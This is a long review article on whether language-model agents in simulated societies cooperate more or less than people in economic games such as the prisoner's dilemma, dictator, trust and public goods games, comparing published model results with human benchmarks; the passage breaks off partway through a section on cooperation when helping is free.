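# Prosocial bias in simulated societies of language-model agents, and how it distorts forecasts of cooperation

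## Simulated societies, cooperation games and the human benchmark

Prosocial bias in a simulated society is a systematic tendency of the simulated agents to cooperate, share or agree more than the people they represent. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text and can make a plausible choice when given a written description of a situation. Researchers assign these agents the roles of people, firms, states or AI companies, let them interact, and base forecasts on the results. If the agents treat one another better than the real actors would, the forecasts will overestimate coordination.

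Whether they do varies with the model and the game, and has to be tested against a human benchmark, meaning data from people who played the same game under the same rules. Economists and psychologists have collected such data since the 1950s, mostly with a few very simple games.

### How an agent society runs

An LLM agent is a language model prompted to act as a participant, choosing actions or writing messages on its turn. An agent society is a population of these agents interacting under fixed rules. The language model supplies only the decisions, while an ordinary computer program applies the rules, keeps score and controls what each agent reads.

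*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes a complete prompt from a two-player game of ten rounds. The prompt first explains that both players pick Option J or Option F each round, and that the points depend on the pair of choices. It then gives the history, in which both players chose J for four rounds and the opponent chose F for the next two while the agent stayed with J. It ends by asking for a choice in round seven. The model answers in text, and the program extracts the choice, obtains the opponent's choice, looks up the points, adds a line to the history and sends the prompts for round eight.

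The choices have meaningless labels, J and F, because a word like "cooperate" could hint at the expected answer. Affonso also shuffled such labels between trials. In a set-up like this, the history in the prompt is the agent's only memory of the game, so shortening or rewording it changes what the agent can react to. Larger societies use the same loop but add more to the state, such as a network of neighbours, a market price or a round of messages before each choice. In self-play, every agent is a copy of the same model.

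### Proxies and delegates

People run these simulations for two purposes, and excess cooperation means something different in each.

Researchers sometimes use agents as proxies for people. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define LLM social simulations by this use, in which the output should serve "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". Simulations are attractive because they cost less and can try out policies that nobody could test on a real population. For this use, any difference between how agents and people behave is an error, whether the agents cooperate more or less than people do.

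In other cases the agents act on behalf of people or firms. Companies already sell shopping assistants that complete purchases, and Affonso points to emerging marketplaces in which AI agents negotiate on both sides. When a firm lets an agent bargain over its supply contract, the agent's own inclination to cooperate affects the outcome, so a forecast has to predict that inclination. Human data can then be used to measure what changes when people delegate the job, but no longer to judge whether the forecast is correct.

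If a model cooperates 70% of the time in a game where people cooperate 37% of the time, its rate is 33 percentage points too high as a proxy for people. The same rate may be exactly right for an AI delegate, provided that the deployed agent runs on the same model with similar instructions. That is a large proviso, because the client can simply tell the agent to bargain hard. Some simulations do not make clear whether an agent stands for a person or a delegate. An agent that plays an AI company, for example, could represent the company's human directors or the software that negotiates for them. Readers cannot judge whether its cooperation is excessive until the researcher specifies which.

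### Five games and how people play them

Most of the evidence comes from social dilemmas, where each party gains by defecting (benefiting itself at the others' expense) but all do better if all cooperate.

The best known cooperation game is the **prisoner's dilemma**. In Affonso's version, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Economists call the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0). In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) require that T > R > P > S and that 2R > T + S, so that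 mutual cooperation yields the largest joint total.

Affonso, citing meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, puts average human cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas at about 37%. This average is a useful reference point, but cooperation varies with the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that in one-shot games the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences in cooperation. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that some of the games failed the two conditions above. Once they dropped those games, the effect of risk disappeared. In their own three experiments, with 1,993 participants, they found one robust effect, which was that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, (R − P)/R. This gain is 0.67 in Affonso's version. The temptation to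 defect, (T − R)/T, lowered cooperation only when the same people played several games with different payoffs. A human benchmark for a simulation therefore has to come from a game with similar payoffs.

A **public goods game** extends the dilemma to a group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses the rules of an experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

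People contribute 37.7% of what they hold on average, according to Affonso, but contributions vary with the conditions. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that contributions rise when each token returns more, when players can talk, when groups stay together and when the instructions frame the game positively. They fall when players are experienced and when the experimenter asks people beforehand what they expect the others to do. So a researcher who has each agent predict the others' moves before choosing should compare the agents with people who had to do the same.

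The remaining three games are about dividing money. In the **dictator game**, one player splits a sum, such as $10, with another who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study found an average gift of about 28% of the sum. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one re-examination of Engel's results, by Zhang and Ortmann (2014). They judged the results robust with one exception. They found that letting dictators take money as well as give it had a significant effect, while Engel had found none.

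In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, collected 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4%, and responders turned down 16.2% of offers. Average offers vary widely between studies, from 26% in one in Peru to 51% in one in Japan. A generous offer in this game may come from kindness or fear of a refusal, so it is weaker evidence of prosocial motives than an equal offer in a dictator game.

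In the **trust game**, both players start with $10. The sender passes on any part of it, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much as they like. *Cultures of Kindness*, a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, found that across 84 replications senders passed on 50.9% of their money and receivers returned 36.5% of what they could have returned. With tripling, the sender gets back about $1.10 per dollar sent, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even. The average share sent ranged from 9% to 89% across replications, and differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variation. The published version, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), covers 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants. It found that whether the counterpart was simulated significantly affected the amount sent, so data on how people treat each other may not reliably predict how they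 will treat machines.

All these baselines share a limitation when compared with LLM agents. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded every study without real money at stake because they considered hypothetical choices different, but an LLM agent's payoffs are only numbers in a prompt. This difference could explain part of any gap between agents and people, and the published averages cannot show how much.

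### Conditional cooperation and the decline over rounds

When people play the same public goods game repeatedly, they start by contributing around half of their tokens and then give less and less, without quite reaching zero. Teo treats this decay as one of the regularities that a faithful simulation has to reproduce. Affonso reports a similar decline in the prisoner's dilemma when the number of rounds is fixed and known, with human cooperation typically falling to between 10% and 20% in the last round.

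The mix of people in the group explains much of this. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants in a one-shot public goods game how much they would contribute for different average contributions by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and a third were free riders. In a later experiment, reported in *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) counted 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free riders and 12% "triangle" contributors, who give more as others give more, up to a point, and then give less.

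Cooperation can decline in such a mix even if no one changes strategy. Suppose a group has three conditional cooperators and one free rider, who gives nothing. Each conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in round one and then matches the other three members' average contribution from the previous round. Each sees contributions of 10, 10 and 0 in round one, so each gives 6.7 tokens in round two, 4.4 in round three and 3.0 in round four, a 70% drop from round one. Real groups decline more slowly. If a fourth conditional cooperator replaces the free rider, all four give 10 tokens in every round. A simulated population that lacks only the free riders could therefore match people almost perfectly in round one and be badly wrong by round ten.

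### Three kinds of error

An agent society can therefore differ from the human benchmark in at least three ways. The average is wrong if the simulated cooperation rate is higher or lower than the human one. The response is wrong if agents react differently from people when stakes, partners or history change. The spread is wrong if agents differ from one another less than people do, or in different ways.

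In a hypothetical example, ten people each play a public goods game with 20 tokens twice, once in a group where the others give 4 on average and once in a group where the others give 16. Five of the people match the others' average contribution, three give nothing and two always give 10. Ten agents built on a single model face the same two situations, and all ten make identical choices.

| | Average gift when others give 4 | Average gift when others give 16 | Overall average | Range of individual gifts |
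|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 10 | 7 | 0 to 16 |
| Agents, first prompt | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 to 11 |
| Agents, adjusted prompt | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 to 8 |

With the first prompt, all three errors are present. The agents give 3 tokens too many on average, their gifts rise by 2 tokens from the stingy group to the generous one while people's rise by 6, and none of them free ride. The researcher then rewords the prompt until the overall average is right. The agents in the last row would pass any test that compares overall averages, but they still give 2 tokens too many in the stingy group and 2 too few in the generous one. In the strict sense, "prosocial bias" means only the first error, giving too much on average. But a forecast usually concerns a situation that nobody has observed yet, and there it matters at least as much how the agents' giving changes with the situation.

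The distinction also helps in interpreting successful predictions. Anthis and colleagues cite a test by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), the largest to date when they wrote, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across a large set of survey experiments, after correction for measurement error. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups, so agents that were too agreeable by the same amount in both would still predict it correctly. The result is therefore encouraging evidence about response but provides little evidence about the average level.

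Anthis and colleagues illustrate the difference in the spread of responses with an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2024). In the game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, receives them, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. People's requests varied widely, with a median of 17, while the models asked for 19 or 20 almost every time.

Published meta-analyses mostly pool averages, so they offer little information about how much choices vary. Oosterbeek and colleagues regretted that they had no data on how offers varied within a study. Teo instead used round-by-round data from 96 people in St. Gallen and compared whole distributions with two statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance choices would have to move to turn one distribution into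 the other. Even a good score on these can mislead. Human choices vary partly because people follow different strategies, such as cooperating conditionally, free riding or always giving 10. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, also scatters choices more widely, but Teo found that this recovers some of the human dispersion without the strategic process behind it.

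### Why researchers expected agents to be too nice

The expectation came from the way developers build chat models. A base model has learned only to predict text, which includes plenty of cheats and cynics. Developers then train it further on instructions and on human judgements of its answers, to turn it into an assistant that people will pay to use. Anthis and colleagues argue that assistants tend towards positivity and subservience, and that an "aligned" or "friendly" model may give unrealistically agreeable or prosocial responses when it plays an ordinary person. They compare this to social desirability bias, the habit of human respondents of giving the answer that makes them look good. That habit also biases the human data that researchers would use to correct the models. They mention, as a possible symptom, a finding by Xie and colleagues (2024) that GPT-4 was more trusting than people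 and, unlike people, became more so when the prompt told it that it needed to trust the other player. Teo also found that instruction-tuned models opened a public goods game with higher contributions than their base versions. The argument is plausible, but it concerns only one of the pressures in training. Training models to reason at length may have the opposite effect, since Teo cites experiments in which models trained this way free-ride more in public goods games.

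## Early chat models against human players in one-shot games and the prisoner's dilemma

The belief that language models are nicer than people took hold in 2023 and 2024, when researchers had chat models play the classic games many times and compared the results with human data. In most of these early results the models were nicer, as the argument from training suggests. The belief is now outdated, because it rests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and their contemporaries, which developers have long since replaced. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models and found that four were consistently more generous than people and two consistently less. Even the early experiments show a more complicated pattern than the belief implies.

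### A Turing test made of games

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, has by far the largest human sample in this early work. Its game data came from MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments, and covered 88,595 people in 59 countries, mostly college and high school students. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got the same instructions and played each role in separate sessions, usually 30 per game.

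Mei and colleagues tested whether a model's play looked human by drawing one of its choices and one human choice at random. Whichever choice was more common among people won. GPT-4 won 45.2% of these comparisons, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%, while a randomly chosen person wins 39.5% and loses 39.5%. GPT-4 therefore passed, but GPT-3.5 lost more often than it won.

This test rewards typical choices, so a program can do well on it without matching the mix of choices people make. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, 45.1% of people cooperated, so defection counts as the more human choice. A program that always defected would win 45.1% of its comparisons and tie the rest, although its cooperation rate would be 45 percentage points too low. GPT-4 cooperated too often, in 91.7% of sessions, and lost half its comparisons.

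| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in round one | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |
| Dictator game: average gift out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Trust game: average amount sent out of $100 | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Trust game: average amount returned after $50 was sent and tripled | $59 | $113 | $89 |

The two trust rows are calculated from the average payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. As a receiver, GPT-4 returned about $30 more than people did. As a sender, it was only about $2 above the human average, yet this was the other role in which its play looked less human than a person's. GPT-4 generally sent about half, whereas people tended towards the extremes and a sizeable group sent everything.

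The models' choices also varied little in other games. GPT-4 offered exactly $50 every time it played the dictator or the ultimatum game's proposer. Neither model ever gave nothing as a dictator, returned nothing in the trust game or contributed nothing to a public good, although many people did each of these things. Mei and colleagues caution that they were comparing one model asked many times with many people asked mostly once, and that a single person might vary just as little. That is a fair point about the model as an individual, but a simulated town filled with copies of it still lacks the free riders who drag human cooperation down over time.

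They also estimated what the players seemed to be maximising, using the formula b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff. A purely selfish player has b = 1, and a player who cares only about the total has b = 0.5. Across all games, 0.5 fitted GPT-4 best and 0.6 fitted people best. In the ultimatum game, however, the best fit was 1. GPT-4's equal offers in that game look fair, but they were also profitable, earning it about $46 on average against human responders. Human proposers, whose lower offers were refused more often, earned $34. As a responder, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1.

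Mei and colleagues wrote that the differences might fulfil the dream of AI that is "more human than human", and suggested that such models might suit negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. Wadley reported this in the University of Michigan's press release, along with the caveat that the models' preferences were much narrower than people's. In a simulation of human negotiators, however, the models' generosity is an error.

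Other developers' models showed the same pattern. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, compared five developers' flagship models with the same human data in the summer of 2024. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 100% for Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Each model's choices clustered around a few values. Of all the versions tested, an older GPT-3.5 came closest to the human distribution, probably because its choices varied more.

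### A one-shot game with the opposite result

GPT-4 could also cooperate less than humans. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, repeated an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues in which 162 Japanese students played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player either kept the money or gave it to a partner, who received double the amount. If both players gave, both doubled their money. A player who kept the money while the partner gave ended up with three times the original sum.

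The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. GPT-4 cooperated significantly less than the students, and its cooperation rate stayed about the same whatever the stakes. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 roughly matched the students at 100 yen but, unlike them, cooperated slightly more as the stakes rose.

The order of the questions affected the models' cooperation more than the size of the stakes did. Each prompt listed three games, and all three models cooperated most in whichever came first and least in whichever came last. Averaged over all stakes, GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated about as often as the students did at 100 yen, but this was a coincidence. Polachek and colleagues point out that a researcher who ignored the order effect could easily conclude that the models imitate people.

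Several differences between the experiments could help explain why GPT-4 cooperated far more than people in one and less in the other. In the five-round game, cooperating first can encourage the partner to cooperate later, which is impossible in a one-shot game. Polachek and colleagues also spelled out the payoff matrix and asked for a one-letter answer. The samples of people differed too. Since it is unclear which of these mattered, a forecaster can't treat either gap between GPT-4 and people as a general bias and subtract it.

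### A hundred rounds against a random opponent

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The study varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting.

Fontana and colleagues first checked that the models could follow the game by asking them about the rules, past moves and scores, and found a source of false cooperation. When the prompt contained the full history, Llama 2 stopped cooperating with an opponent that always defected after 5 to 10 rounds, as expected, but then gradually resumed and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Without such a check, researchers running a simulation could easily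 mistake the renewed cooperation for forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues suspect that it came from both a built-in preference for positive options and trouble extracting information from long prompts, and they used the ten-round window from then on.

The three models then differed sharply in how much defection they put up with:

- Llama 2 mostly cooperated with opponents that defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds. Its cooperation collapsed when the rate was between 30% and 40%, and it hardly ever cooperated with opponents that defected 60% of the time or more.
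- GPT-3.5 had no clear threshold. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with opponents that defected more than half the time, and it never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent that always cooperated.
- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent cooperated every single time, in which case it did so almost always too.

Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and that Llama 3 was closer to them. The human side of this comparison is weak because they ran no human sessions and relied on earlier experiments in which people played one another, often in games that could end after any round. They compared strategies rather than cooperation rates. In unfavourable conditions, they report, people tend to defect from the start, while the models' play resembled "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the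 opponent first defects and then always defecting. These strategies differ little against an opponent that defects half the time, since grim trigger then cooperates in only two of 100 rounds on average. The difference is larger with friendly opponents, where Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came close to cooperating unconditionally, while people usually still retaliate in some way if the opponent defects.

A random opponent also makes it hard to distinguish generosity from poor play. Its moves don't depend on the model's, so cooperating can't make it cooperate more. Against an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time, cooperating earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per round and defecting earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. Llama 2's cooperation may reflect generosity or a failure to detect that its moves didn't affect the opponent's. The prompt also named the options "Cooperate" and "Defect" instead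 of using neutral labels.

### One defection and no forgiveness

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, in ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. The choices had the neutral labels J and F. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0.

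One of the programs defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in every later round, finishing with 90 points to its partner's 10. If it had returned to cooperating in round two, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82, for a joint total of 154 instead of 100. GPT-4 therefore gained by continuing to defect, and standard game theory also prescribes defection when both players know which round is the last. But a model with a strong general leaning towards joint welfare should have gone back to cooperating.

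The result held under nearly every change Akata and colleagues tried. They shuffled and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game. When they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it still defected in all ten rounds. It began to cooperate again after a defection when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, a hint that has the same effect on people.

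None of this shows up in self-play. Two copies of GPT-4 scored 80 points each, which means they cooperated in all ten rounds. A forecaster who simulated a society of only such agents might conclude that their cooperation is robust. But a single defection by a human or a different model could permanently end cooperation in any pair where it occurred. The agents can thus be too cooperative before a defection and too unforgiving afterward. GPT-4 also played the last round like any other, whereas people typically cooperate less in that round.

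Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Participants knew they might face a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4. One group played against the ordinary version and the other against a version that had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. With the prediction step, both players cooperated slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and participants were more likely to believe they were playing a human. Their scores in that game didn't change. Because nobody played another person, the experiment provides no human benchmark for GPT-4's cooperation rate.

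In the coordination game, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often settle this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated, it predicted the program's moves correctly from round five onwards but kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to take turns only when it had to make the prediction before each move. So a model's choices can be a poor guide to what it can predict about others, and a researcher could avoid the model's own inclinations by asking it what people would do.

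### Predicting what people give

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict people's choices in dictator games. They collected the instructions of 108 experiments from 12 countries, including unpublished ones. For each experiment, they gave GPT-4 the instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country concerned and estimate how many would make each choice. In a dictator game, such a prediction depends only on the model's estimate of how generous people are.

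In the 94 standard games, people gave away 30.6% of the money on average, close to the 28% in Engel's meta-study. GPT-4 predicted an average of 42.4% and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games.

For 41 of the experiments, Capraro and colleagues could compare whole distributions:

| Share of people who give | Actual | Predicted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
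| everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices cluster at giving nothing, half and everything, but it underestimated the share of people who give nothing by about a third and predicted two and a half times the actual share who give everything. Its estimates for individual amounts are less precise than the averages, because GPT-4 often gave one figure for a range of amounts, such as "more than half", and Capraro and colleagues then divided that figure evenly among those amounts.

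The error grew in eight games where the dictator could also take money from the recipient. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything under these rules, but it still expected an average gift of 17.6%, whereas real dictators took an average of 16.7%.

Six further games offered a choice between giving everything and giving nothing, and differed from each other in a single verb. When the generous act was to "boost" the other person, 5% of people chose it, and GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. When the selfish act was to "steal", 29% refrained, and GPT-4 predicted 55%. Both predictions were far too high, but the difference between them, 18 points, was fairly close to the actual difference of 24. GPT-4 failed to predict other effects of the wording.

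The bias remained when Capraro and colleagues kept only papers that had appeared online before 2021, or only experiments in English-speaking countries. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) turned the collection, now 106 sets of instructions, into a public test and added the newer GPT-4o. Both GPT models again underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat failed to reproduce even the general pattern.

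Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism comes either from the training text or from the later training on human feedback. The first explanation has some support, because people are optimistic about dictators too. *Humans expect generosity* (2017) reports that the most common guess about a dictator's gift was an equal split, and that in most conditions only 10% to 15% of participants guessed that the dictator would keep everything. A model that had learned these expectations would predict too few selfish people, as GPT-4 did. But the participants seldom guessed that anyone would give more than half, so human optimism can hardly explain why GPT-4 predicted too many people who give everything away.

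## Twenty-five models compared: cooperation differs by developer and generation

Many researchers still describe language models in terms that fit the early chat models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, relying on experiments with those early models. Affonso had already compared 25 mostly newer models in April 2026 and found that their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

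### The same games for every model

The models came from seven developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) and played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds. Affonso recorded 51,906 trials. The ten games that measure cooperation are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other games about sharing a resource or a bill. A model's cooperation rate pools all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest.

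The models were much more alike in other kinds of games. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordinating with a partner and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth (how well they reason about what others will do). The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, compared with about 0.5 for the 25 cooperation rates. A researcher therefore can't infer how much a model will cooperate from its scores in these other games.

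The 25 models' cooperation rates average 39%, close to the 37% that people reach in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The closeness is a coincidence of which models were sampled, and only four of the 25 come within two percentage points of the human rate.

### How much depends on the opponent

Affonso used two designs, which matters when interpreting the results. Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the opponent's last move). Each pairing had five trials. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each.

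This makes it risky to compare a small model with a large one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's four larger models, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's opponents cooperated in about 50% of rounds, while Opus 4.6's cooperated in about 72%. Both models mostly reciprocated. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5.1% after a defection, compared with 92.8% and 4.5% for Opus.

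If Opus had reacted the same way to opponents that cooperated only half the time, it would have cooperated in about 0.5 × 92.8 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 49% of rounds after the first. It actually cooperated in about 68% of those rounds, and Haiku in about 37%. So roughly 20 of the 31 points between them could come from how often their opponents cooperated. This rough estimate probably overstates the opponents' effect, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a partner that cooperates, so some of the cooperation Opus received was a response to its own.

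The contrast between the extremes survives any such correction. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time.

### Changes from one version to the next

The comparison over time is safer within a product line, where every version was in the same design:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
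| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation fell eightfold between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 50.3% to 6.3%. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall, to 1.5%, but that figure compares a Mini with a Nano, which is a smaller model. By the paper's own figures, a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection roughly double, from 49.7% to 93.7%, rather than increase 33-fold as Affonso warns.

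The larger models show no steady trend. Cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each estimate comes from only 56 to 90 trials and has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points, but both changes are too large to be explained by sampling error.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. That seems right for Anthropic's larger models, which are all within 2.5 points of each other. But OpenAI's models span 52 points and Google's span 48, so knowing that an agent runs on a model from either company doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave. Affonso attributes the differences to each company's post-training methods, which is plausible, but comparing finished models can't identify the cause.

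### Three patterns in the last round

When both players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it. The models handled this very differently:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

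Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 played the last round like the one before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round nine, then defected in every game in the last round, and GPT-4.1 did nearly the same. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Sonnet 4.5's behavior was between that of the two 4.6 models and that of Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso thinks Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, because its written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, but concedes that Opus may not have reasoned backward from the end. Either way, its 57% cooperation rate probably understates how often two copies would cooperate with each other. Opus hardly ever cooperated after a defection, so most of that 57% must come from games in which the opponent was still cooperating. Two copies that had cooperated for nine rounds might almost always do so in the tenth. This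 is a guess, because Affonso ran no self-play with the larger models.

Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%. By that standard, Opus cooperates far too much and Gemini 3 Pro slightly too little. But the human rate depends on how experienced the players are. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed five earlier experiments in which 340 participants played the whole repeated game several times. In most versions, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon became low. People learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on, and with practice they started defecting earlier.

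In the last round, Gemini 3 Pro thus behaves like experienced players. But a forecast based on it could still wrongly predict that an agreement with a known end date will hold until the final period, even though experienced people would start to break it sooner.

### Which human rate to compare with

Affonso places the human baseline of 37% near the middle of the models' range. That figure comes from Mengel's one-shot games, whereas the models played ten kinds of repeated games against opponents that included programs built to defect. Mengel found that in repeated games, the temptation to defect explained differences in cooperation better than the risk of being the only one to cooperate. The payoffs also differ. In two of Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 6 or 7 points, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would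 do at least as well as two who always cooperated, so these games fail the second condition Gächter and colleagues set for a prisoner's dilemma.

A repeated game with human players gives quite different baselines. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with data that Montero-Porras and colleagues had collected from people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Of Affonso's 25 models, 17 cooperated more than 28.5% of the time, 14 more than 37%, and six more than 56.1%, two of them by less than a percentage point. Eleven models therefore count as too cooperative or not cooperative enough depending on which of the two human rates the researcher uses.

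Round one is a cleaner comparison because the opponent hasn't moved yet. Opus 4.6 cooperated in all its first rounds, Gemini 3 Pro in 87% and GPT-5 Nano in 2%. In the five-round classroom game that Mei and colleagues used, 45% of people cooperated in the first round. The payoffs and number of rounds differ, but those differences can't easily explain gaps of 40 points or more in both directions. It would be better to compare the models with people who played against the same fixed strategies. Economists have run such experiments, including *Facing the Grim Truth*, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots.

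Gao and Raffo's results also show that a model's average cooperation rate can be close to the human average even when the model responds wrongly to a change in conditions. Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners, almost exactly the reverse of the human rates. Its average over the two conditions was 39%, compared with 42% for people. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions.

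### Failing to help when help is free

A model that defects in a social dilemma may only be trying to maximise its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that explanation by using a setting where helping carried no penalty. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. The sender kept its own copy of anything it sent. The prompt told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

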